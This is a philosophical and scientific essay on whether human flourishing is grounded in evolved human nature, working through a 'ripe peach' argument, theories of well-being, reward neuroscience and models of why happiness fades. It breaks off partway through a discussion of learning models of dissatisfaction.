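# Is human flourishing grounded in evolved human nature, and would that grounding survive technological change?

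## What is being claimed when flourishing is traced to evolved human nature?

Human flourishing is a human life going well, as a whole, for the person who lives it. Philosophers since Aristotle have looked for its basis in human nature, the traits and capacities that people share as members of one kind. Darwin's theory gave this idea a biological form. Natural selection shaped the human brain, and what people enjoy, want and miss depends heavily on how their brains work. In *Thoughts on flourishing*, an essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Brink Lindsey (2023) gives a version that many readers would accept. He writes that we are evolved creatures, and that a genetic constitution nobody chose limits both what is possible for us and what is "salutary", though culture leaves enormous room for variation within those limits. Biology clearly limits what people can do, but the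 claim that it also limits what is good for them is a claim about value and needs an argument.

Philosophers usually call flourishing "well-being". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses that term for what is ultimately good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good or beautiful. It cautions that the word "flourishing" may bias the discussion towards natural teleology, the idea that living things have ends built into them. Well-being also differs from excellence, since a doctor who dies nursing the sick through an epidemic may have lived an excellent life while badly harming her own well-being.

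### The argument from a ripe peach

Someone bites into a ripe peach on a hot afternoon and enjoys it. A long argument can start from that bite:

1. The experience is good for the eater.
2. It is pleasant because of an evolved reward system.
3. So human nature is part of what makes the experience good.
4. So we have reason to keep that nature.
5. That nature, and the goods that rest on it, will last as technology changes.

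Step 1 is the modest claim that the experience of eating a peach makes the afternoon go better for the eater, apart from any use the body makes of the fruit's sugar and water. One peach does not make a life flourish, and Step 1 requires only that the experience add something.

Step 2 is a biological claim. The reward system is the set of brain circuits that make some outcomes pleasant, make us pursue them and teach us how to get them. Neuroscientists call the brain's pleasure reaction to something "liking" and the pull of a reward or its cue "wanting". "Wanting" can occur without pleasure. The system's response to sweetness makes sense in the world where our ancestors evolved. As the psychologist Steven Pinker points out in *Against Nature*, lean years were never far away and nobody could get too much sweet food. Ancestors who relished ripe fruit ate more of it and tended to leave more descendants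 with the same taste.

This explanation supplies causal grounding, the claim that evolved systems explain why we can have valuable experiences and find them pleasant. It doesn't explain why a pleasant experience is good for anyone. For that, step 3 needs constitutive grounding, the stronger claim that fitting our nature is part of what makes something good for us. The phrase "part of what makes it good" is ambiguous, because it can describe a cause of the experience or a reason for its value. Step 3 adds something to step 2 only on the second reading, and evidence about taste buds and ancestors can't establish that claim without an ethical argument.

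Suppose one person enjoys eating a peach, and a brain implant gives another person exactly the same pleasure from licking chalk, which does them no harm. If human nature matters only because it causes us to enjoy certain things, the chalk-licker's afternoon goes just as well as the peach-eater's. But if a pleasure is good partly because it fits our nature, the chalk-licker may be missing something, even though the two experiences feel the same.

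Some philosophers would use step 2 to argue against step 1. Selection would have given us a taste for sugar, and the conviction that sweet things are good, whether or not that conviction was true. An argument that a belief's origin gives us reason to stop trusting it is called a debunking argument. So the same evolutionary history can be used to support the value of pleasure or to challenge it, depending on which other premises one adds.

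"Human nature" also has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* separates five traditional uses of the phrase, including whatever in us does not come from culture, the blueprint that directs our development, and the mature form that members of the species ought to reach. Two senses matter most for the peach argument. Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, take the first from the philosopher Allen Buchanan. It is statistical, and defines human nature as the traits that most mature humans have, that resist training, and that help to explain widespread behaviour and how we differ from other animals. Groll and Lott prefer a second sense, human form, which is the characteristic way humans live and develop. It serves as a standard by which an individual can be sound or defective. A common trait can still be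 a defect by this standard. If hunger stunted most of the children in a country, stunting would be common there, but each stunted child would still fall short of the human form.

A liking for sweetness is plausibly part of human nature in the statistical sense. It is harder to say whether it also belongs to the human form, and the answer affects how much step 3 can establish.

Step 4 moves from value to action, usually by claiming that we have a pro tanto reason to keep our nature, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. Some philosophers go further and hold that morality forbids certain alterations of human nature outright. Others accept what Groll and Lott call the Inert View, on which the fact that a trait belongs to human nature is not by itself a reason for or against it.

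There are two routes to step 4, and they support different conclusions. Someone who accepts constitutive grounding can say that changing our nature changes the standard that makes things good for us. Someone who accepts only causal grounding can still say that we should look after the reward system because it gives us pleasure. But this second reason is instrumental, so it no longer applies once something else supplies the pleasure equally well, and it never applies to parts of our nature that bring us nothing good.

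Step 5 makes one forecast about human nature and another about the goods that depend on it. These are separate forecasts because either human nature or the goods it first made possible could last without the other.

### What the theories of well-being make of the peach

How much of this argument someone can accept depends on what they think well-being consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of which things are good for a person from the question of what makes them good. Step 3 answers the second question, so two people can agree completely on what belongs in a good life and still disagree about step 3.

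Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is in itself good for a person and only pain or displeasure is in itself bad. For Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, the value of the peach would depend on how intense the pleasure is and how long it lasts. A boiled sweet or the chalk would be worth as much if it gave the same pleasure. A thoroughgoing hedonist holds that pleasure is good because it is pleasant, so human nature may cause the pleasure but isn't what makes it good. The encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical theorist who agrees that only pleasure is good for us but thinks it is good because it fulfils our nature. She keeps the hedonist's list of goods but accepts constitutive grounding.

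The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked. If hedonism is true, a perfectly simulated peach would be as good for her as a real one, and so would a simulated friendship. Many people reject the claim about friendship. Hedonists reply that this rejection rests on common-sense intuitions that themselves need defending, and the encyclopedia entry treats the dispute as open.

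According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. The peach is good for the eater because she wanted it. If a stranger hands her a peach that she had not thought of wanting, a desire theorist can point to the wish to keep eating that she has from the first bite. This brings the theory very close to hedonism, since some philosophers define pleasure as an experience that the subject wants to continue. More careful versions count only the desires that a person would have if she knew the relevant facts, which rules out a craving for a peach that she doesn't know is rotten inside. Evolution helps to explain why she wants sweet things, but on this view the peach is good for her because it satisfies that want.

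Objective list theorists hold that certain things benefit people whatever attitude they take to them. Friendship, knowledge and health are common entries, and some theorists add pleasure. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, doubts that pleasure belongs on the list. To qualify, he thinks, a thing must be desirable, meaning that most people want it and welcome it once they have it, it satisfies them durably, it can benefit them unnoticed, and they miss it badly when it is gone. Pleasure as such tends not to satisfy durably; the pleasure of eating a peach, for example, lasts about two minutes. It might still count on Reichlin's scheme as a small part of something else, such as an aesthetic experience or an afternoon with a friend.

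His view also matters for step 3 because it gives human nature a part in explaining what is good for us without adopting the theory that relies on it most. He says that desirability rests on "basic features of human nature", so friendship is good for us because we are social animals, and knowledge is good for us because we are intelligent ones. But he wants neither a metaphysical theory of human nature nor a single ideal of human perfection.

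That theory is perfectionism, on which a good life develops and exercises the capacities that make up human nature. Some philosophers who call themselves perfectionists instead list objective goods without mentioning human nature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) makes clear. Both groups agree that nothing is good because people desire it or enjoy it. A perfectionist about human nature will therefore ask which capacities a person exercises in eating the peach, rather than how much pleasure it gives. A trained palate might count, and so might the sociability of a shared meal. Eating the peach quickly and alone would count for little, however good it tasted.

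Perfectionism about human nature includes constitutive grounding. It descends from Aristotle's function argument, which identifies a being's good through its characteristic activity. A perfectionist accepts the principle behind step 3 but may well doubt that the pleasure of a peach, with which the argument began, is an instance of it. She also has the difficult task of explaining which properties are central to human nature and why developing them is good for the person who does so.

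### Where fitness, reward, pleasure and flourishing part

People discussing evolved human nature can easily confuse fitness, reward, pleasure and flourishing. Fitness is an organism's expected success in leaving descendants, which natural selection favours. A reward is an outcome that the reward system leads us to pursue. Pleasure is the enjoyment that may come with a reward. Flourishing is a person's life going well as a whole.

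When a couple have sex using reliable contraception, the act adds almost nothing to their expected number of descendants, but their reward systems respond much as they would without it, so they still seek sex out and enjoy it. Whether it contributes to their flourishing depends on the rest of their lives. It may contribute a good deal if they are fond of each other and want to choose when to have children. If they are using sex to put off the end of a miserable relationship, they may enjoy it just as much but benefit little or even be worse off.

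Reward can also occur without pleasure. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives its user a very strong desire for it every morning but no pleasure when she takes it. Similarly, someone may keep pursuing sexual encounters that she no longer enjoys.

Pinker uses contraception, adoption and vows of celibacy to refute the idea that people strive to spread their genes. He argues that natural selection can influence behaviour only by shaping the brain that produces it. People whose brains made them enjoy sex, friends and children tended to leave more descendants in the conditions where those brains evolved, and the enjoyment remains when the conditions change. Pinker warns against treating the metaphorical "goals" of genes as our deepest and truest motives.

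Fitness can also rise while welfare falls. Lindsey describes the coming of agriculture as a long decline in average welfare, with harder work, poorer food and worse health, during which the human population grew from roughly 5 million to 1 billion by 1800. Population growth is only a rough measure of fitness, and historians may dispute how bad farming life was. But if Lindsey's account is broadly right, our ancestors multiplied for ten thousand years while the typical life got worse.

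Anyone who traces flourishing to evolved human nature has to say which part of the evolutionary account grounds it. If fitness did, contraception would be bad for nearly everyone who uses it successfully. The traits that selection produced are more plausible grounds, such as our capacities for pleasure, attachment and reasoning, whether or not they now increase the number of our descendants.

### Three tests of stability

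Step 5 is the claim that human nature and its goods will last as technology changes. Technology can threaten them in three ways, and a good that survives one may not survive another.

In the simplest case, human nature, including the reward system, stays the same, but the goods of flourishing could still suffer because our surroundings change. According to Pinker, people lived as foragers in small nomadic bands for 99 per cent of human existence, and our brains are adapted to that life. The taste for sweetness that once led people to ripe fruit now operates where sugar is always within reach. Biologists speak of evolutionary mismatch when a trait shaped in one environment does harm in a very different one. Not every novelty is a mismatch, since contraception is as new as junk food and many people are better off for it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing artificial intelligence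 to support flourishing, similarly notes that what supports people under scarcity may differ from what supports them under abundance.

More radically, technology could change the reward system itself. Philosophers discuss such changes as a form of enhancement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines as biomedical intervention to improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Drugs that lift the mood of healthy people are among its standard examples. A treatment might make a peach taste far better than any peach does now, or make plain water just as delightful. The chalk-licker's implant would also change the reward system. If pleasure is good simply because it is pleasant, such changes could be pure gain. If its value depends partly on fitting our nature, we need to know whether the altered person still has that nature or has a new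 one with goods of its own.

The remaining possibility is that technology removes the need for human effort while leaving the peach and the palate unchanged. Suppose that machines plant, prune and pick better than any grower. The eater loses nothing, but the grower may lose a great deal, because part of what was good in her life was raising fruit that other people needed. On a theory that counts only pleasure, she is worse off only if she enjoys life less, but on a theory that gives weight to achievement, she may be worse off even if she is content.

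Advances in artificial intelligence have made this a public question. Human Progress' *The Psychology of an AI Utopia* (2026), an essay prompted by that year's World Economic Forum in Davos, asks what purpose humans, who evolved under scarcity, would have left if AI and robots met virtually all their needs. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk given at Google DeepMind in July, thinks the worry is premature. He expects people to be "drenched in meaning" for a long time, because every human institution will need rebuilding and anyone who works hard at using AI now will benefit. Part of his evidence is his own busier life, which is weak support for a general forecast, but he also observes that the United States took forty years to make the best use of electricity. He does expect more leisure eventually, though probably not in his lifetime, so his view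 of leisure differs from the essay's mostly on timing. Both still face the question of what would become of the grower once nobody needs her fruit.

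## How does the brain make a simple pleasure pleasant?

Step 2 of the peach argument is that the fruit is pleasant because of an evolved reward system. A good way to test this is to trace the signal from sugar on the tongue into the brain, since much of what neuroscientists know about pleasure comes from watching animals taste sweet things.

On the tongue, sugar binds to a receptor made of two linked proteins. Nerves carry the signal to the brainstem, which relays it to the thalamus and the taste cortex, where the taste and its strength are registered. The signal also reaches the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, and a group of structures deep in the forebrain. The two that matter most here are the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output. The accumbens also receives signals from the hypothalamus and from regions that deal with memory,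 emotion and planning, as the review *The gut–brain axis in appetite, satiety, food intake, and eating behavior* describes. The brain's response to a peach can therefore depend on hunger and past experience as well as taste.

Sugar can also affect the brain without being tasted. Mice that lack part of the machinery for tasting sweetness still learn to prefer sugar water because of its calories, and according to the review *Dietary sugars*, the sugar still raises dopamine in their brains. Sweetness without calories is a weaker reward. In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues found that a sweet taste alone made animals prefer a food and eat more of it, but that without nutrition it lost most of its power to keep them working for more. An animal may therefore return to a food for reasons that have little to do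 with enjoying it, so how much it eats is a poor guide to its pleasure.

### "Liking", "wanting" and learning

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought dopamine was the chemical basis of pleasure. Cells in the midbrain release this messenger into the accumbens and neighbouring regions, and food, sex and addictive drugs all raise dopamine levels. The neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine connections turn sensations into "the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure", though he later withdrew the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure.

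Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, shared the general view until experiments on rats changed their minds. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they argued that reward consists of three processes that usually occur together: "liking", "wanting" (which they also call incentive salience) and learning, which links cues, actions and outcomes. Suppose a woman walking home smells peaches at a fruit stall and finds herself turning back. Her turning back reflects "wanting", and her pleasure when she bites into a peach is "liking". If she takes the same street for more the next day, she has learned where the peaches are.

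The quotation marks show that these processes can occur without awareness. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of the drug too small to produce any feeling they could report. They said that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

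Researchers measure "liking" in animals that can't describe their feelings by watching their faces. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. In a typical experiment, reported in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) ran a weak sugar solution into rats' mouths through a fine tube for one minute and filmed them from below. Going through the video frame by frame, they counted tongue protrusions and paw licks as signs of "liking", and gapes, head shakes and chin rubs as signs of disgust. Because the rat does nothing to get the sugar, the method separates its reaction to the taste from its motivation to get it.

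If a rat falls ill after tasting something sweet, it will later gape at the same taste instead of licking its lips. The sugar hasn't changed, so the reaction must depend on how the rat's brain now evaluates the taste, and can't be only a reflex that sugar sets off. Facial reactions can't settle whether the rat also feels anything. But their similarity across species makes it likely that the reaction is old and inherited, which step 2 partly depends on.

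### Taking dopamine away and adding more

Dopamine does not appear to produce the pleasure of tasting sugar. Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the accumbens and neostriatum of rats. Rats in this condition can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food under their noses and starve unless someone feeds them. Yet they showed the normal "liking" reactions when sugar solution ran into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a sedative that makes food more palatable to healthy rats increased their "liking".

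A toxin used to remove dopamine might damage other things too, or leave just enough dopamine behind. *Reward without dopamine* (Cannon and Palmiter, 2003) avoided both problems by using mice genetically altered so that they couldn't make dopamine. These mice preferred sugar water to plain water, and they preferred saccharin too, so calories can't be the whole explanation. Once they began to drink something sweet, they licked faster and for longer than normal mice, but they started drinking less often and took fewer licks overall. Even young mice that had never eaten with dopamine in their brains preferred sugar.

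The opposite experiment is to raise dopamine and see whether pleasure increases. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) reports on mice whose brains clear dopamine slowly, leaving 70 per cent more of it between their nerve cells. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner, paused less and ran more directly to the goal. They also learned the task in fewer trials. But when they tasted sugar, their faces showed no more "liking" than those of ordinary mice.

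In people, too, suppressing dopamine reduced how much they wanted food or drugs but not how much they liked them, according to studies cited by Robinson and Berridge. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine cells, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards in general. Wanting and liking may also separate in some psychiatric illnesses. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015), in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, found that people with depression or schizophrenia often have trouble pursuing rewards and learning from them, while some aspects of their conscious enjoyment seem surprisingly intact. If so, someone who has stopped ringing her friends may still enjoy their company.

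The 2025 review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* accepts that changing dopamine can alter wanting without altering liking, but treats this as an exception, often caused by artificial interference or conditions such as addiction. That seems fair as a description of how often the two separate, since most people who want a peach enjoy it when they get it. But the experiments are meant to show that the brain produces wanting and liking by different means, which requires only that one can change without the other.

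Researchers also disagree about how dopamine increases pursuit. In *Putting desire on a budget*, Beeler and colleagues link dopamine to how much energy an animal will spend. They cite experiments in which changing dopamine didn't affect which food animals chose when all of it was free, but did affect how hard they would work for the food they preferred. On this account, the eager mice in the runway may have become more willing to make an effort, without sugar itself attracting them more. On both accounts, extra dopamine doesn't make the sugar more pleasant.

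Robinson and Berridge say that most researchers on emotion no longer equate dopamine with pleasure, though they also quote prominent addiction scientists who still write as if the two were the same. They are judging how well their own theory has been accepted, but other groups now use it routinely. For example, a 2026 review of opioids and overeating, *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, divides eating for pleasure into "liking" and "wanting" and assigns them to overlapping but distinct circuits.

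For the peach argument, this means that a strong desire for something doesn't prove that we enjoy it. Brains really can want something without enjoying it, though Parfit's imaginary drug, which its user craves every morning and never enjoys, exaggerates this. So we can't learn what natural selection made us enjoy just by looking at what people pursue.

### The hotspots

If dopamine doesn't produce "liking", the best-supported candidate is the brain's own opioids, natural relatives of morphine. Researchers inject a tiny amount of an opioid-like drug into one spot in a rat's brain, run sugar into its mouth and count the facial reactions. The count rises sharply when the drug goes into one of a few small regions, which Berridge and his colleagues call hedonic hotspots, and hardly changes in most other places. Berridge (2009), in *‘Liking’ and ‘wanting’ food rewards*, describes hotspots of about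 a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum. Researchers have also found hotspots in the insula, the brainstem and the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead.

Murata and Berridge identified the newest hotspot, in a region beneath the accumbens that receives signals from the nose. An opioid drug there raised rats' "liking" reactions to 173 per cent of normal, and two other drugs had effects at least as large. The same opioid cut the reactions to 61 per cent of normal when given a millimetre or two to the side. The drugs in the hotspot produced no facial signs of pleasure before the sugar arrived, so the hotspot seems to amplify a pleasure that something else, such as a taste, must trigger.

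The experiment used only one dose of each drug. After the opioid injection, activity also increased in two of the other hotspots, which may be a sign that the hotspots work as a network. Neither increase survived the statistical correction for checking many regions at once, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Almost all the work on hotspots comes from Berridge's laboratory and its collaborators. Independent evidence comes from Zurich, where Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026), in *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, recorded from a class of cells in the accumbens while well-fed mice drank condensed milk. Cells towards the front became less active during drinking, and when the researchers used light to keep them active, all 13 mice drank less. The same treatment at the back had no statistically reliable effect. This supports the finding that the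 front of the accumbens has a special role in eating for pleasure. But the researchers measured licking at a spout, not facial reactions, so they may have found a control on consumption rather than on enjoyment.

### Dopamine and prediction error

One reason dopamine looked like a pleasure signal is that it often rises when something good happens. Many neuroscientists now explain this by prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. After each experience the animal adjusts its expectation by some fraction of the error. Suppose a peach counts as 10 units of reward, and the woman at the fruit stall corrects half of her error each time:

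- On her first visit she expects 0 and gets 10. The error is +10, and her expectation rises to 5.
- On her second visit she expects 5 and gets 10. The error is +5, and her expectation rises to 7.5.
- Months later she expects 10, but the peaches have sold out and she gets 0. The error is −10, and her expectation falls to 5.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys that were learning to expect fruit juice. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the cells fired at that signal instead, because the monkeys could now predict the juice but not the signal. If the juice didn't come, the cells fired less at the moment it was due.

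Something can be pleasant even when the prediction error is zero. When the woman's expectation has reached 10, a good peach produces no error, but it may still taste delicious. Pleasures often fade as we get used to them, but that needs a separate explanation.

The prediction-error account also raises the question of whether animals need dopamine to learn. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005) discusses mice that could not make dopamine and were too inactive to learn a maze. After a dose of caffeine, they learned where the food was, which researchers discovered by restoring their dopamine and testing them again. So animals can learn about at least some rewards without dopamine. Yet dopamine can also be enough to strengthen a habit. In *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction*, researchers found that stimulating dopamine cells at the moment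 of reward could make animals start seeking the reward and continue seeking it. Stimulating the cells in place of a cue did not have this effect. Dopamine therefore seems to contribute to both learning and "wanting", and scientists still dispute how the two roles are related.

Human brain scans show a similar division between the cue and the reward. In *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, activity in the accumbens while people looked at a food cue differed between the offers they later accepted and those they declined. When the juice came, a region of the prefrontal cortex responded most strongly. This looks like "wanting" followed by "liking", but the researchers call that interpretation an inference because they did not ask participants how much they enjoyed the juice.

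### Why the same taste can please one animal and not another

Whether the sugar in a peach can taste sweet, let alone pleasant, depends on what kind of animal eats it. Cats are indifferent to sugar, and in 2005 Xia Li and colleagues showed that the cat's gene for one of the two proteins in the sweet receptor is broken. Cats' ancestors lived on meat, so they probably lost little when the gene stopped working.

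Pleasure also varies within one animal. The physiologist Michel Cabanac reported in 1971 that people who enjoyed a sweet drink found it unpleasant after taking in a large amount of glucose, though they could still tell it was sweet. He argued that a sensation is pleasant when it signals something useful to the body at that moment, so a cool hand is pleasant to someone who is too hot and unpleasant to someone who is shivering.

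Salt is an even clearer case. Rats normally show disgust when a very salty solution runs into their mouths, but when their bodies are short of sodium they lick their lips at it. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a certain lever meant a squirt of solution far saltier than seawater, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then lowered the rats' sodium levels. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran up to it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium. Their need for salt had made the lever attractive at once, which would not have happened if "wanting" depended only on past prediction errors.

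Researchers know less about how the body's needs reach the circuits for pleasure. In *Hypothalamic neuronal circuits regulating hunger-induced taste modification*, a study of mice, switching on certain hunger cells made the animals lick more at sugar water without making them better at detecting it. The researchers concluded that hunger had made the sugar more enjoyable. But licking can reflect "wanting" as well as "liking", so the mice may only have "wanted" the sugar more. Another possible link is orexin, a messenger made only in the hypothalamus and involved in hunger. Injecting it into the rear of the ventral pallidum increases rats' facial "liking" reactions to sugar, according to the review *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*.

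All this is strong evidence for step 2 in the case of sweetness, because changing the species, the bodily state or the chemistry of a hotspot can make the same sugar more pleasant, less pleasant or not pleasant at all. Liking sugar when we need energy and disliking it when we have had too much are both normal human responses, so human nature doesn't supply a fixed list of pleasant things. A theory that appeals to pleasures that "fit our nature" has to allow for both responses.

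### Music, friendship and understanding

A defender of the peach argument will want to extend step 2 from fruit to things that matter more in most lives, and there is some reason to think she can. Berridge and Robinson describe a widespread view of dopamine as a "common neural currency" for nearly every reward that animals and people seek. The early brain scans they cite showed changes in dopamine's target regions even when people played a video game about tanks.

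Drug experiments provide stronger evidence, because they change the chemistry and test whether the experience changes. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave people a drug that raises dopamine before they listened to music, and on another day a drug that blocks it. They enjoyed the music more on the first drug and less on the second. For friendship, Tristen Inagaki and colleagues reported in 2016 that people felt less socially connected while taking a drug that blocks opioids for several days. Both results suggest that higher pleasures use some of the same chemistry as sensory ones.

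The music result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that dopamine has nothing to do with "liking". One possible explanation is that much of the pleasure of music comes from waiting for a phrase to resolve, so "wanting" is part of what the listener enjoys. Another is that people find it hard to separate "wanting" from "liking" when they rate their own feelings. Neither explanation has much direct evidence. Reybrouck and Eerola (2022), in *Musical Enjoyment and Reward*, describe conflicting results on the part that dopamine and several hormones play in musical pleasure. They think biological mechanisms are a leading reason why this pleasure can be so strong, but that culture is just as important in triggering it.

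There is less evidence about the pleasure of understanding. Min Jeong Kang and colleagues (2009) scanned people reading trivia questions and found that the caudate, another target of dopamine cells, was more active when people were more curious about the answer. But curiosity is a desire to know something, and the satisfaction of grasping a proof might depend on quite different processes.

Two pleasures may differ even when a scan shows activity in the same region for both, because one region can have several functions. In Marinescu's mice, the same accumbens cells became less active when the mice drank milk and more active when they received an electric shock. In rats, neighbouring patches of the brain can have opposite effects on "liking". A scan that shows activity somewhere in the accumbens doesn't reveal which of these is happening.

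Brain activity can also occur without the experience that normally accompanies it. In *Can they Feel?*, the philosopher Graham (2018) discusses a study of 15 patients who were awake but unresponsive after brain injury. In all of them, electrical stimulation that would be painful to a healthy person activated part of the cortex that responds to touch and pain. But that region had lost its working connections to others that seem necessary for awareness, so the patients probably felt nothing. Graham treats activity in the right network as good evidence of a feeling, though not proof. The same caution applies to pleasure, and more strongly when we ask whether two pleasures feel alike.

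Suppose, though, that the pleasures of a peach, a string quartet and an evening with an old friend all depend on the same opioid hotspots. Step 2 would then cover all three, and evolved systems would help to explain why any of them is pleasant. It wouldn't follow that they are good for us in the same way or to the same degree. The evening also involves knowing someone and being known by them, and hedonists and their critics already disagree about whether that adds to a life beyond the pleasure it brings.

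## Why would natural selection make happiness fade?

People who get a pay rise or move to a bigger flat usually enjoy it for a while and then get used to it, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. This adaptation is puzzling if evolved systems make things pleasant, as step 2 of the peach argument claims, because one might expect a brain that can produce pleasure to keep producing it for someone whose life is going well.

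In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2005) treat happiness as a tool for comparing actions, one that works best when its scale adjusts to a person's circumstances. By happiness they mean how good someone feels at a given time, which is much narrower than flourishing.

### Happiness as a measuring instrument

A forager looking for fruit sees where the trees and the dangers are and chooses a route. Her harvest *y* depends partly on her choice and partly on luck, and it gives her an amount of happiness *V(y)*. She judges each route in advance by its expected happiness, the average of *V(y)* over all the harvests it might bring. Fruit stands here for any tangible success that helped our ancestors leave descendants, including health, sex and the well-being of friends and kin.

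A forager's happiness depends on how much fruit she gathers, whichever route she takes. The best route changes from day to day, so an inborn urge to climb the nearest tree would often mislead her. If she likes large harvests, she can choose her route based on where she sees fruit.

If the forager could feel every difference in happiness, any *V* that rises with the harvest would lead her to the best route. But Rayo and Becker add two limits. Happiness has a floor and a ceiling, which they set at 0 and 1, because a body can produce only so much emotion. And the forager can't feel a difference in expected happiness of ε or less, where ε is some small number, so she chooses at random among all the routes within ε of the best. The best *V* therefore leaves as few inferior routes as possible in that group.

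Rayo and Becker work out which *V* would yield the most fruit and assume that natural selection would eventually have spread it through the population. They don't follow mutation and inheritance from one generation to the next. They compare natural selection to an employer who can't see how hard people work and so pays a bonus for results.

### Ten fruits or eight

Suppose the best route yields 10 fruits on average and the next best yields 8. Harvests on both routes vary normally, with a standard deviation of 2. The gap in expected happiness between the routes is

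∫ *V(y)* [*f*(*y* | best) − *f*(*y* | next best)] d*y*,

where *f* is the probability density of each harvest. A harvest of 12 is likelier on the better route, so the bracket is positive there. A harvest of 6 is likelier on the worse route, so the bracket is negative. The two densities cross once, at 9. To make the gap as wide as possible, *V* should be at its ceiling for every harvest above 9 and at its floor for every harvest below. The best *V* is therefore a single step, with no shades of happiness in between.

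A step at 9 is ideal for telling these two routes apart. But other routes may average 9.5 or 9.9 fruits, and as ε shrinks, the forager confuses the best route only with others that are almost as good. To separate 10 from 9.9, the step should be at 9.95. In the limit it is at 10, the expected output of the best action.

The table compares this step with gentler scales, then shows what happens if fruit becomes more plentiful and the two routes yield 20 and 18.

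| Average yields | Happiness scale | Best route | Next best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | *V* = *y*/100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 10 and 8 | Even rise from 0 at 5 fruits to 1 at 15 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 10 and 8 | Step at 10 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 20 and 18 | Step at 10 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 0.00003 |
| 20 and 18 | Step at 20 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

If ε is 0.05, a forager with the first scale can't tell the routes apart, while one with the step at 10 easily can. When the yields rise, a step at 10 makes her happy almost every day on either route, so she picks one at random and loses an average of one fruit a day. Moving the step to 20 lets her tell the routes apart again, but it also brings her average happiness back to 0.5, even though she has twice as much fruit as before the yields rose.

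People's happiness comes in degrees, and the argument still holds when the model allows for this. In an appendix, Rayo and Becker replace the floor and ceiling on happiness with a strain on the body that grows as happiness moves away from its healthiest level. The best *V* is then a straight line or a smooth S-shaped curve, depending on how the strain grows. In every case it is centered on the harvest the forager should expect, so her happiness still returns to its average when that expectation changes.

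### Habit and envy

The step has to follow what the forager could achieve, which can be estimated partly from her past harvests. The model derives habituation from this dependence on the past. If changes in her luck tend to last, yesterday's harvest is the best predictor of today's, and the step should be set at that level. She is then happy only if she does at least as well as yesterday. If older harvests also help to predict today's, the step should follow a weighted average of them, and she will take longer to get used to a change.

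She already takes the best route, so only luck determines whether her day is happy or unhappy. Rayo and Becker note that many languages link the word for happiness with fortune.

Other people's harvests are another guide. Six fruits is a good harvest in a drought, when everyone else averages five, but a poor one when they average twelve. If the forager shares her neighbours' conditions, the step should be at their average. On this account, people can care about their relative position even if outranking others brings no advantage in itself, because their neighbours' results are evidence of what was possible.

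Habit and comparison can also work together. If some luck is shared and some is personal and lasting, the step should equal the forager's own last harvest plus the change in her neighbours' average. Suppose everyone gathers 10 fruits, and then her neighbours start gathering 14 while she still gathers 10. In the first season her step is 10 + 4 = 14, and she falls well short. In the next season her neighbours' average doesn't change, so her step returns to 10 and she is as content as before. The model predicts that envy fades too, and that a neighbour who has always been richer bothers us less than one who has just overtaken us.

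A shrewd forager could slack off today to enjoy beating a low target tomorrow if the target depended on what she actually gathered, but not if it depended on what she knew she could have gathered. Rayo and Becker add that people tend to underestimate how much they will adapt, so they may seldom be tempted to do this.

### Learning from dissatisfaction

Rayo and Becker's explanation relies on the limits of feeling and perception. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, offer one that could hold without those limits, which is that dissatisfaction helps an agent to learn. They simulated simple programs learning by trial and error to find food in a small grid of squares. The food square gave an objective reward *r* of 1 and an empty square gave 0. The programs learned from a different quantity, the subjective reward:

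*w₁r* + *w₂*(*r* − expectation) + *w₃*(*r* − aspiration)

The middle term resembles the prediction error in theories of dopamine. The last term compares the reward with a level the researchers chose for the program. They tried more than a thousand combinations of the three weights and recorded how much objective reward the best program of each kind collected.

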